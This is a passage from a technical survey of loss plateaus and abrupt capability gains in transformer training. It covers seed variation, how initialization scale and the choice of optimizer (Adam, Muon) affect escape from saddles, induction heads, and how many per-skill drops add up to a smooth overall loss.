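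With some seeds, some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. Runs of the same size learned it at very different steps, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The other tests were repeating a word seen earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and identifying which of two people received something. Even small models learned to repeat the word early, but at about the size of the smallest GPT-2 model, most runs never learned to identify the recipient.

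Inserting 16 attention maps from the first successful checkpoint into the previous one closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints. Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by inserting one map at a time and keeping those that most raised the probability of the correct token. In the copying test, the heads included one that attended to the previous token and one that attended to the token to be copied, and the model needed both. Before the change, both heads spread their attention nearly evenly.

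This is good evidence that attention limits the last step, though choosing the heads by their effect on the same prompt makes a large result more likely. The capability also appeared at different times for different prompts of the same kind. In seven of the 410-million-parameter runs, the top heads for different copying prompts overlapped 4.7 times as much as random choices would on average, but in one run only 1.4 times as much. A run's waiting time for one prompt therefore only approximates its waiting time for the skill.

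The spread between the ten runs cannot be attributed to the initial weights alone. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the additional runs for *PolyPythias* and changed the seeds for the initial weights and the training data together. The code shuffles documents before joining them into sequences, so the runs see different sequences as well as a different order.

In their own analysis, van der Wal and colleagues found much less variation than Baherwani and colleagues did. They fitted a model with five successive states to statistics of the weights and recorded when each run moved from one state to the next. At 14 million parameters, the four transitions fell at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000, with spreads of only 700 to 3,500 steps between seeds. In the largest model, however, the first transition came at step 18,000 with a spread of 22,600 steps, even after they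 excluded two runs with sudden spikes in the loss.

Both results can be true, because statistics of all the weights average over many heads, while the model's output on one prompt may depend on only a few. Likewise, different seeds reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but from about step 10,000 their answers agreed only moderately with each other.

### Seeds and known attention patterns

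The correct attention pattern is unknown for most language tasks, so Baherwani and colleagues also used two synthetic tasks where they could specify it. In one, which they call the sparse linear map, each output bit indicates whether the sum of s particular input bits is odd or even. They used a one-layer transformer with eight heads and a width of 128. Models trained with different seeds learned the output bits in different orders and at different times.

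With 8 input bits, the model learned the task for every value of s. With 16, it struggled when each output depended on about half the inputs. With 32, it had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps, except when each output depended on a single input or on all of them. These results are averages over three seeds, so they can hide a mix of successful and failed runs.

In the cellular automata, the pattern to learn is simple, because each cell depends on a window of three cells in the previous state. A four-layer model had to work out from the context which of 256 lookup tables was in use. The plateau lengthened steadily as the number of cells grew from 4 to 256. At 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. Every batch contained the same number of tokens, so batches with longer sequences had fewer of them.

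Adding more successive states to the sequence also generally lengthened the plateau, but could shorten it at first, because a very short history gives the model too little information to identify the lookup table. The number of tables, the number of rule applications per step and the number of possible cell values hardly changed the plateau as long as the task remained learnable.

Adding a bonus to the correct attention scores shortened the plateau in the cellular automata, including at 512 cells, and in the linear map. With 16 inputs and s = 8, the model learned the linear map in under 1,000 steps, whereas without the bonus it had made almost no progress after 10,000. Since the bonus is the same for every seed, it should also remove most of the variation between seeds, but Baherwani and colleagues did not measure this.

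Baherwani and colleagues added heads of a fixed size, which widens the model, and the final loss fell in both tasks. They also divided a fixed width of 128 among more heads, to separate the effect of the number of heads from that of width. Even with 128 heads of one dimension each, the model learned the linear map quickly, but it was much slower on the cellular automata and ended with a slightly higher loss there. They think that each head needs enough capacity on the cellular automata to store information about the rule.

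They suggest that each head searches independently for the right pattern, so more heads make an early success more likely. The calculation for linear attention gives a similar prediction because the head with the best start grows fastest. The experiment does not distinguish the two explanations, and it measured final loss instead of the time to the drop. One could test them by resetting individual heads to new random weights during the plateau. If one head already leads, resetting it should delay the drop much more than resetting any other.

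More layers did not help with the linear map, and models with 8 or 12 layers failed to solve it in 10,000 steps. More layers did help with the cellular automata when there were many lookup tables. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that replaces attention with a learned fixed mixture of positions, learned the linear map about ten times as fast as the transformer but did worse on the automata. Five other alternatives to attention did worse than the transformer on both tasks.

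In a last experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained models with 160 million parameters on either nested brackets or patterns from neural cellular automata before ordinary text, with four seeds for each variant. Both kinds of synthetic data tended to help models learn to repeat earlier words sooner, but neither consistently helped with numbered lists. In one seed, only the model first trained on the automata patterns could identify the recipient after 5,000 steps. Baherwani and colleagues caution that four seeds are too few, given how much the time before an ability appears varies.

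### Two clusters of outcomes

If waits vary widely and drops are short, finished runs should fall into two groups, those that have escaped the plateau and those that have not. Suppose a single unit follows dv/dt = v² with ε = 0.01, and training stops at the median wait of 148 time units. Half the runs will have escaped by then, and if the drop takes two time units, fewer than 1% will be in the middle of it.

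In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds per model size, and to count, using 250. They tested the models on longer sequences than those in training. At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that did well and one that did badly. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but the most common result jumped. With only one run at each size, improvement can therefore look abrupt or smooth, depending on the seeds.

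A strict accuracy measure could have created these clusters, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also measured the highest loss on any token in each sequence, which changes continuously, and still found two clusters.

The experiment on larger models started from two pretrained Qwen2.5 models with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer. Training continued on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions from the MMLU test. When questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 runs of the 500-million-parameter model split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to produce answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With more than 20% questions, all 80 runs scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did so already at 10%. The ordinary training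 loss of the same kind of run formed a single smooth cluster.

Some of these outcomes come from runs that were not stopped during a plateau. The small models in the addition and counting tasks had already learned to handle sequences of the training length. In a third task, turning statements into questions, most of the 80 six-layer models learned the correct grammatical rule and scored 100% on new sentence types, while some learned a simpler rule and scored 0%. Both rules fit the training examples of questions equally well, and longer training may never move a model from one to the other. Waiting times explain clusters only if the failed runs would succeed later. Training a few failed runs for longer would test this.

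### Initial weights, data order and gradient noise

The theory predicts how much the waiting time varies because of the initial weights, but runs also differ in data order and gradient noise. No study seems to have fitted the measured spread of waiting times to the spread predicted from the initial weights, though Nguyen and Reddy come closest.

The variation also depends on the data. In Liao and Liang's runs, the slower of the first two seeds took 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as the faster to begin copying when the document repeated the old value 5 or 8 times, but at most 1.05 times as long with 12 or 16 repetitions. They located the start of copying to within 100 steps, so they could still have detected a ratio of 1.5 at step 400. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) trained models of six sizes with three seeds each, and the step at which they learned a hard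 task typically varied between seeds by 300 to 3,600 steps.

Gradient noise probably affects some plateaus more than others. At the zero fixed point, every example's gradient is zero, so the noise is tiny while the weights are small. It makes the growth rate fluctuate from step to step, but these fluctuations should largely average out over a long plateau. At a plateau where the model already has a partial solution, the noise may not vanish. It can push the weights along the escape direction and replace the random initialization as the source of variation between seeds, or it can delay the escape, as more noise did in Sahasrabudhe's experiments.

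The distribution of waits may not be enough to tell whether the spread comes from the initial weights or from noise. If normally distributed noise pushes a deviation that grows exponentially, the logarithm of the effective starting size has a standard deviation of about 1.1 in either case.

Separating the effect of the initial weights from that of the data order requires varying them independently. For example, five sets of initial weights combined with five data orders give 25 runs. Whichever factor matters more, runs that share it will have more similar waits before the loss drops. The Pythia runs do not allow this comparison because, by design, no two of them share either seed.

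### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on how much the waits vary and on the size of the effect. Because waits often have a long upper tail, their logarithms are better suited to a statistical test. To detect that one setting has a plateau r times as long as another, each setting needs about

n = 1 + 15.7 (σ / ln r)²

seeds, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the wait. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It assumes that the logarithms are roughly normal and vary equally in both settings.

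The table covers the range of variation that Sahasrabudhe measured with three seeds.

| Standard deviation of the wait, relative to its mean | Seeds per setting for a factor of 2 | For a factor of 1.5 | For a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3 | 6 | 24 |
| 40% | 6 | 16 | 72 |
| 71% | 15 | 40 | 194 |

Three seeds are enough only when the effect is large and the plateaus vary little between seeds. Ten seeds are a reasonable start if the expected effect is a factor of two. They also give a first estimate of σ, from which one can calculate how many more seeds are needed.

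Pairing runs can reduce the number of seeds needed. In the test that divides the initial weights by ten, both runs use the same random draw, which cancels much of the variation between seeds. For weights that follow dv/dt = v², the plateau lasts ten times as long in the second run for every seed, even if its length varies widely between seeds. Runs with different numbers of heads can't be paired this way, because their initial matrices have different shapes.

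Leaving out runs that never reach the drop makes the slower setting look faster than it is, and counting the end of training as their waiting time does the same to a lesser degree. The median waiting time across all runs is still valid if more than half of them reach the drop. For a full comparison, a log-rank test can include runs whose waiting time is known only to exceed the length of training. Medical researchers use this test when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

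Comparing success rates takes more seeds than comparing long waits. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from an 80% one takes about 39 seeds per setting. When all ten runs of a Pythia model learn to copy a string, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten runs would succeed about one time in twenty.

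## Shortening a plateau and what it costs

Raising the initial scale is the most direct way to shorten a plateau near zero, because larger weights need to grow less before the loss falls. How much this shortens the plateau depends on how many small weights multiply each other. The table gives half-way times under gradient flow for equal weights whose target product is 1.

| Initial scale | Product of two weights | Product of three weights |
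|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

With two weights, a tenfold larger start halves the wait. With three, it removes about nine tenths of it.

### Larger initial weights

Zhang and colleagues varied the scale of the initial weights in simulations on data with three patterns of unequal strength. The plateaus gradually shortened as the scale rose, because training passed farther from the saddles. At intermediate scales the plateaus were less pronounced, but the network still learned simple approximations before more complex ones.

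The structure of the initial weights also matters. Linear networks that started from large low-rank weights went through only the later plateaus. When the rank of those weights matched the task, the loss fell exponentially without any plateau. This start would be ideal, but it is rarely possible to know the right rank for a language model beforehand.

Large random initial weights let a model fit its data while its internal features barely change, which researchers call lazy learning. For example, a network might output the sum of 1,000 products a_i b_i and have a target of 1. If the weights start at about 0.1, changing each by about 5% is enough to reach the target. If they start at about 0.001, they have to grow roughly thirtyfold. With large initial weights, a network with hidden units therefore fits the data mostly by recombining random features that stay close to their initial state.

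A smooth exponential fall in the loss is a common but unreliable sign of lazy learning. The low-rank initial weights that matched the task also produced such a curve, but the trained network had the low-rank weights typical of feature learning. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that feature learning depends on how close the initial weights are to an invariant manifold of low effective width, not on their size alone.

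### The initial weights of real transformers

Zhang and colleagues used an initial scale of 10⁻⁶ for most of their networks and 0.005 for linear attention. GPT-2 draws most of its initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, as do many later language models. It also divides the initial weights of the matrices that produce each block's output by the square root of the number of blocks. The smallest GPT-2 has 24 blocks, so the weights in these matrices start with a standard deviation of about 0.004.

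Jacot and colleagues found a dividing line in initial scale for wide linear networks, which is about 0.036 at a width of 768. Most of GPT-2's matrices start at roughly half that value, and the output matrices at about a ninth of it. Narrower models can be much further below the line. At a width of 64, the line is 0.125, so an initial scale of 0.01 is about 12 times smaller.

Layer normalisation makes GPT-2's weights less close to zero in effect than these numbers suggest, because the entries that enter each block have a typical size of 1. A rough calculation then gives the size of everything in the first attention block:

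- The entries of the queries, keys and values have a typical size of about 0.55.
- The attention scores, after the usual division by the square root of the head's size, have a standard deviation of about 0.3. A token whose score is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.4 times as much attention as an average one, so the attention map starts nearly even.
- A block that attends to a single token adds entries of about 0.06 to a vector whose own entries are about 0.02. With attention spread over 100 unrelated tokens, the added entries shrink to about 0.006.

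The value and output matrices are therefore large enough for the query and key matrices to get a usable gradient from the first step. In such a model, mainly the useful part of the weights is near zero, because a random matrix is almost perpendicular to the one a task requires. Raising the initial scale increases this part, but also increases the random remainder by the same factor.

Some training recipes set the output matrices to exactly zero, so that each block initially passes its input on unchanged. This starting point is not a fixed point of training if the value matrices have ordinary size. In the two-weight model, starting at a = 0 and b = 1 gives a half-way time of 0.6, compared with 4.6 when both start at 0.01. In the first step, the output matrix gets a gradient but the value, query and key matrices do not. They start to get gradients once the output matrix is no longer zero. If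 the value and output matrices both started at zero, the head would never learn.

### Initial scale and the solution a model finds

Two models can fit the training data equally well but learn different things. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave transformers a number x followed by two instructions, and the model had to output the result of applying both. Each instruction was to add 5, add 1, subtract 2 or subtract 8.

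Of the 16 possible pairs of instructions, 14 had correct targets in training. The pair (3, 4) had a deliberately wrong target, x − 6 instead of x − 10, and (4, 3) never appeared. When tested on (4, 3), a model that has learned the separate instructions answers x − 10, while one that has memorised pairs and ignores their order answers x − 6.

Models with small initial weights answered x − 10, and models with larger ones answered x − 6. Deep models with even larger weights failed on pairs they had seen in training. GPT-2 showed a similar trend. The proposed explanation is that small weights have to grow, and learning four instructions takes less growth than learning ten unordered pairs. All these models were trained using Adam with weight decay. The reported accuracies are the best over nine learning rates, so the difference may be less clear in a single run.

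*Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) found a similar preference across several compositional tasks and amounts of data. It compared small initial weights and strong weight decay with large initial weights and weak decay, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the initial scale. On a set of logic questions, the models with small weights also converged faster. Small initial weights therefore do not always lengthen training, perhaps because memorising each case separately takes longer than learning a rule.

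Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, disputes the advice that smaller initial weights are always better. On a controlled compositional task, a narrower range of conditions led to the reasoning solution at small initial scales. Applying weight decay during only one quarter of training gave an accuracy of 0.93 on new combinations, compared with 0.91 when it was applied throughout. With the same total decay, applying it in the middle of training gave 5 to 9 times the accuracy of applying it early. Moving the start of the decay window by only 100 steps could raise the average accuracy from 0.15 to 0.61, and the best window depended on the initial scale. A fixed recipe for scale and decay may therefore not carry over to another task or model.

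Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, found that tiny changes in initial scale can determine which of two sorting algorithms a transformer learns. They used AdamW to train transformers with two layers and one head per layer to sort 16 different numbers. Removing the second attention layer made no difference in some trained models, but in others it reduced the share of correctly sorted sequences to almost zero. Only the models that used both layers could sort much longer sequences. The table shows how the outcome depended on the initial scale, with 100 seeds per row.

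| Initial scale of layer 1 | Initial scale of layer 2 | Models using both layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 0.010 | 0.013 | 100% |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0% |

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with larger weights gets larger gradients and learns the task first. The equations for small weights make it plausible that a small difference in starting size could matter this much. If three small weights are multiplied together, a weight that starts at 0.013 reaches 1 when one that starts at 0.01 has reached only about 0.04. If only two are multiplied, the second weight has reached about 0.77 by then. These figures assume gradient flow, and AdamW should weaken the effect.

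Changing both layers' scales together had no consistent effect. At very small scales, each algorithm appeared in about half of the runs. At intermediate scales, the favoured algorithm varied with the exact value, and at very large scales nearly all models used only the first layer. Using both layers is not always better, since models that relied on one layer handled long sequences better when the task was to find the smallest number. Both kinds of model reach almost zero training loss, so these differences can't be seen in the loss.

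### Adam and escape from zero

Theorists often replace Adam with sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount against the sign of its slope. *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025) compared the two on a language model with 160 million parameters. Sign descent with momentum closed 96% of the performance gap between stochastic gradient descent with momentum and Adam, but Adam reached the same result as sign descent with three quarters as much training.

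Like Adam without gradient noise, sign descent escapes in a time that hardly depends on the initial scale. The number of factors also has little effect. In the limit of small steps and with a target of 1, a product of two small equal weights reaches half the target after about 0.7 time units, and a product of three after about 0.8.

*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) proves a more general result for a family of training rules with a parameter q, where q = 2 is gradient flow and q = 1 is sign descent. Each entry of the model is a product of L weights, with the first starting at zero and the others at λ. The convergence bound contains the factor λ^(q(L−1)). For three weights and λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.0001 under gradient flow and 0.01 under sign descent, so the guaranteed speed is much higher for sign descent. The result covers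 products of separate weights, which are only a rough model of the query and key matrices in attention.

Jacobs and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained models on new tasks. Accuracy with a small learning rate differed enormously between the optimisers:

| Model and task | SGD, small learning rate | SGD, tuned learning rate | Adam, small learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 19.2% | 93.6% | 95.2% |
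| ViT-large, flower images | 1.0% | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| BERT, recognising paraphrases | 43.9% | 84.8% | 86.0% |

After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the Hessian had fewer and weaker negative eigenvalues with Adam than with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) at a small learning rate, which is consistent with SGD not having escaped a saddle. But tuning the learning rate removed most of the difference in accuracy, and slow training alone would produce the same low scores.

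A similar doubt applies to *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026). In one comparison, SGD with momentum was stuck at a validation loss of about 5.1, while AdamW reached about 1.6 by step 4,000. Between steps 2,000 and 2,400, the weights under SGD moved a total distance of only 0.26, compared with 24.9 for AdamW during its first 600 steps. The weights under SGD were barely moving, but that alone does not show that they were near a saddle. The clearest evidence that Adam shortens plateaus comes from *The emergence of sparse attention*, where Adam was almost a hundred times faster than SGD on the hardest tasks, with both learning rates tuned by hand.

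### Muon and the loss of a learning order

Muon moves all the singular values of a weight matrix at the same speed, so a matrix near zero moves away from it quickly. Long, Gu and Xie (2026), in *Dimension-Free Saddle-Point Escape in Muon*, proved a bound on Muon's escape from saddles that does not grow with the number of dimensions. Optimisers that rescale each weight separately, such as AdamW, have a penalty proportional to the number of dimensions.

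Muon can still get stuck near zero if its steps are too large, and Rhee and colleagues describe weights that jump back and forth across the origin. In the two-weight model, if a starts at −0.01 and b at 0.01, a learning rate of 0.02 reverses both signs at every step, so the product never becomes positive. A smaller learning rate relative to the initial weights prevents this, and so does a much wider network. Muon also keeps overshooting the solution unless the learning rate falls towards the end of training, because its step size does not shrink with the gradient.

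The more serious drawback is that the model no longer learns simple solutions before complex ones. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses linear attention trained on in-context regression with a simplified Muon that has no momentum. The heads learn together under this optimizer, whereas under gradient flow they learn one at a time. The time to learn an input direction of variance λ is proportional to λ^(−1/3) instead of λ⁻², so a direction with variance 0.1 takes 1.6 times as long as one with variance 0.4, instead of 16 times. The proof assumes heads of rank one, as many heads as directions, and initial weights that already line up with the data.

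Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer with softmax attention on sequences that move around a cycle of eight numbers by a constant step. Training included steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The model trained with SGD predicted sequences with an unseen step of −2 almost as well as those with a step of 2. The model trained with full Muon did poorly on the −2 sequences, although it had learned the steps included in training. Its heads contributed more equally than the SGD model's, which suggests that it had learned the different steps separately.

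This disadvantage depends on the data. In another experiment, a network classified images of handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the answer. When the pixel was faint, SGD relied on it less than Muon did and was better at recognising digits without it. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned to use it first, and Muon was better at recognising digits without it. Giving the transformer its training data in a planned order did not restore its ability to handle unseen steps, but controlling the order in which its weights learned helped.

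Small batches may restore some of the missing order. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, point out that gradient noise makes the average sign of a gradient depend on its size. Without noise, gradients of 0.1 and 0.05 both have the sign +1. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, their average signs are about 0.08 and 0.04, so the larger gradient again produces faster growth.

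In Jacobs and Burkholz's model of a two-layer linear network with strong noise, a pattern of strength λ is half learned after about 1.8/√λ units of rescaled time, even if it starts almost at zero. Stronger patterns are therefore still learned first, but without the logarithmic wait near zero. In simulations of matrix reconstruction, small batches separated the patterns more clearly than this formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suspect that their simplified noise, which is equally strong in all directions, leaves out part of the effect.

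The evidence from transformers is weaker. In vision transformers trained with Muon on ImageNet, the effective rank of the query–key product rose by roughly 42% from the smallest to the largest batch. In a Llama language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%, or by 0.3% when the learning rate was raised in proportion. These measurements are of the trained weights, so they don't show whether the models learned patterns one after another or how long any plateau lasted.

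### Learning rate, batch size and warm-up

Under gradient flow, the number of steps spent on a plateau is inversely proportional to the learning rate. But gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature, so a rate that works on the plateau may be too high after the drop. In the two-weight model with a target of 1, the largest curvature is 1 at zero and 2 at the solution, so the limit falls from 2 to 1.

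With Adam, a higher learning rate also moves each weight faster, but the extra noise can outweigh the gain, as it probably did in Sahasrabudhe's runs. A few runs at different learning rates are a better guide than the formula.

Batch size does not appear in gradient flow, which has no noise. Larger batches should therefore help only where noise slows the escape, and each step takes proportionally more computation. Comparing batch sizes by total training examples as well as by steps shows whether larger batches reduce total computation.

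Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually from near zero, delays the escape. A linear warm-up over 1,000 steps moves the weights about as far as 500 steps at the full rate, so it adds about 500 steps to any plateau that outlasts it. This holds for gradient flow and, roughly, for sign descent. If the plateau lasts tens of thousands of steps, reducing the warm-up shortens training little and may make its early phase unstable. With Muon, warm-up also keeps the first steps small compared with the initial weights, which avoids the trap near zero. The weights then grow steadily, so the learning rate can rise with them.

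### The choices compared

The predictions in the table come from gradient flow unless it names another method.

| Lever | Predicted effect | Tested effect | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger random initial weights | Slightly shorter plateau with two small factors, much shorter with three | Gradually shorter plateaus in simulations by Zhang and colleagues | Less feature learning, and memorising instead of learning rules on some tasks |
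| Large low-rank initial weights | No first plateau | Confirmed in linear networks, but later plateaus remained | The right rank is usually unknown |
| Output matrices at zero, others at ordinary size | No long wait for the product of value and output matrices | No direct test of plateau length | Setting the value matrix to zero as well stops the head from learning |
| Adam instead of SGD | Under sign descent, the wait hardly depends on the initial scale | Almost a hundred times faster on the hardest sparse-attention tasks | Formulas for gradient flow no longer predict the wait |
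| Muon | Under simplified Muon, all patterns grow at the same speed | No separate plateaus in matrix factorisation | Poor results on an unseen step in the cycle task, and a need to lower the learning rate late in training |
| Higher learning rate | Fewer steps, in inverse proportion | Rescued SGD in fine-tuning, but lengthened Sahasrabudhe's plateau with AdamW | Instability |
| Larger batches | No effect | Fewer steps in Sahasrabudhe's runs, but not always fewer examples | More computation per step, and possibly less ordered learning with Muon |
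| Shorter warm-up | Saves about half the steps removed | No direct test | Unstable early training |
| Less weight decay at the start | Faster growth from zero | Early decay gave worse accuracy than decay in mid-training in Ali's experiments, which did not measure plateau length | The best timing depends on the initial scale |
| More heads | Shorter plateaus in linear attention | Confirmed in simulations, but slightly longer plateaus in one test on transformers | More computation if the heads keep their size |
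| Repetition in the data | Wait inversely proportional to the number of copies of the relevant token | Shorter plateaus in small transformers | Slower learning later, or a shortcut that fails without repetition |
| Bonus for the correct attention scores | Removes most of the wait for attention | About 100 steps of plateau at any sequence length in cellular automata | Requires knowing the correct attention pattern |

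## Testing the account on induction heads and language models

The best-known sudden change in language model training is the appearance of induction heads. With help from a head in an earlier layer, an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text mentions Marie Curie and "Marie" appears again later, the induction head makes "Curie" the likely next word.

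*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) measured how much a model gains from context by subtracting its loss on the 50th token of a text from its loss on the 500th, so a more negative score means a larger gain. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, the score improved abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed only a small bump.

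To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that attention could use the preceding token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models made the improvement, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models made it earlier. The delay therefore depends partly on the need for two heads to form together. But these measurements do not show where the models were in weight space, so they cannot show whether training was leaving a saddle.

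Something similar happens in BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 paper, *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, in which Angelica Chen and four co-authors tracked the loss, the attention between grammatically related words, and accuracy on a grammar test. This attention appeared during a sharp drop in the loss, and accuracy on the test rose afterwards. Suppressing the attention during training delayed the model's grammatical ability.

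Both results fit the finding that plateaus in small models last until the attention map is right. But any explanation in which an ability depends on a circuit, meaning a group of components that work together, predicts the same order of events.

### Shorter patterns as fixed points

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) provides the most direct link between induction heads and saddles. Each training sequence follows a new random rule. Under a 4-gram rule, for example, the probabilities for the next token depend on the previous three tokens. The model can only infer the rule by counting within the sequence.

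A k-gram estimator finds earlier occurrences of the last k − 1 tokens and predicts the next token from the frequencies of the tokens that followed them. With k = 1 it uses the overall token frequencies, and with k = 2 it does what an induction head does. When Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on 4-gram rules, the plateaus in its test loss matched the losses of these simpler estimators.

Their proof explains why the gradient nearly vanishes there. The cross-entropy gradient for a weight is an average, over all sequences, of the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the weight's effect on the predicted log probabilities. Suppose the model uses only the last token and predicts the right probabilities given that token and the current rule. Suppose also that the effect of a small change in any weight depends only on that token and the rule. The errors then average to zero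 for each last token, so the gradient is zero even though the model is wrong about most individual sequences. The same cancellation creates the saddle at the token frequencies in Chen and colleagues' one-layer model.

Varre and colleagues constructed weights by hand to show that a transformer can reach such a point. In their simplified two-layer model, each first-layer head copies the token a fixed number of places back, and the second layer attends to positions whose copied tokens match. To turn an n-gram solution into a k-gram solution, they set the value matrices of the surplus heads to zero, along with the second-layer weights that read those heads' output. Each of these two groups of weights gets its gradient through the other, so both stay at the zero fixed point while the weights in the rest of the model are large.

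The gradient is exactly zero only in the limit of long sequences and large attention scores. Varre and colleagues bound its size by two terms. One shrinks as the counting estimates become more accurate, and the other is proportional to T√c·e^(−c), where T is the sequence length and c sets the size of the attention scores. With T = 32, this expression falls from about 0.5 at c = 5 to 0.005 at c = 10, so moderately large scores are enough. The need for long sequences matters more. The experiment with attention maps used 32-token sequences and a five-token vocabulary, so each of the 25 possible token pairs occurred only slightly more than once on average.

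That experiment used trigram rules and a model with two heads in its first layer. Attention was uniform at first. At the plateau where the loss equaled the bigram loss, both heads attended to the previous token. The loss dropped again when the second head switched to the token two places back.

The second head was therefore duplicating the first during the later plateau, not sitting at zero. Varre and colleagues' result also covers this case, and this point in weight space resembles the saddles that Fukumizu and Amari constructed by copying a unit. The escape then depends on small differences between the heads, as in Saad and Solla's student network, so a formula based on the initial size of all the weights may give the wrong plateau length.

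The result from Varre and colleagues explains why training slows at each simpler solution. They did not prove that these points have a direction of descent, and they did not calculate how long training takes to escape them.

### How long an induction head takes to form

Muşat and colleagues calculated that the time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the number of pairs in the context. But their model does not start near a fixed point, since it learns even when every weight is exactly zero. When training starts from zero, only 19 independent numbers change, however large the model is.

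The attention weights still depend on the output weight growing first, but the output weight grows from zero at a steady rate, so the formula for the delay does not include the initial scale.

For real text, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* offers a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads begin to form:

steps ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62),

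where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the sequence length reduces it by 35%. The formula covers models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The predicted and observed times, counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both token counts are the number of steps multiplied by B and C, which vary greatly between runs. The agreement between three random seeds at each of six settings is more reassuring.

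Gradient flow does not explain the dependence on batch size, so part of the wait must come from gradient noise. The effect of sequence length is also the reverse of what Zucchet and colleagues found in their recall task. A longer context makes the relevant token harder to find, but in ordinary text it also contains more repeated pairs of tokens and gives the model more to learn from at each step. These benefits apparently outweigh the harder search.

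Repetition had a different effect here than in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments. With batch size and context length fixed, more repeated pairs made induction heads develop faster once they had started to form, but did not clearly change when they started. They tended to start earlier with more repetition, and there were too few runs to rule out a moderate effect.

Induction heads did not form when there was too little repetition. In one set of 60 models, the experimenters varied how often the first token of an earlier pair reappeared and how reliably the same second token followed it. When the second token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often the first token reappeared. Training stopped after a billion tokens, so some of these models may still have been on a plateau.

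### Why the total loss looks smooth

If language models learn hundreds of skills, each with its own plateau and drop, the total loss can still fall smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea to propose why the loss falls as a power of model size and training time. They assume that knowledge comes in units, called quanta, that a model either has or lacks. They also assume that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that the share of examples that need the k-th one is proportional to k^(−(α+1)) for some α > 0.

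Once a model has learned n quanta, the loss it can still remove is proportional to the total share of the quanta it hasn't learned, which is about n^(−α). If the number of steps needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its share, then n grows as S^(1/(α+1)) with the number of steps S, and the removable loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). For α = 0.4, training for ten times as many steps yields about five times as many quanta and roughly halves the removable loss.

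Michaud and colleagues tested this by training small fully connected networks on 500 tasks of unequal frequency. Each task was to compute the parity of three particular bits out of 100. The loss on each task had its own plateau and drop, while the total loss fell smoothly, roughly as a power law.

The two-weight model may explain the assumed learning times. Suppose each task has its own pair of weights and contributes p_k · ½(s − a_k b_k)² to the loss, where p_k is its share of the examples. Its weights then grow at the rate p_k s, and its plateau and drop each last a time proportional to 1/p_k. With an initial scale of 0.01, the drop takes about half as long as the plateau. For α = 0.4, the second task's loss drops 2.6 times as late as the first's, and the third's drops 1.8 times as late as the second's. From the third task on, each drop overlaps the next, so the total loss shows no further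 plateaus.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks with different frequencies, and the average loss fell over a span 22.6 times as broad as the median task's drop. More frequent tasks generally dropped earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80. In another experiment, each of 32 tasks combined its own parity with one shared by all the tasks. The loss on one task paused at about half a bit when the network had learned only the task's own parity, and dropped again when it learned the shared one.

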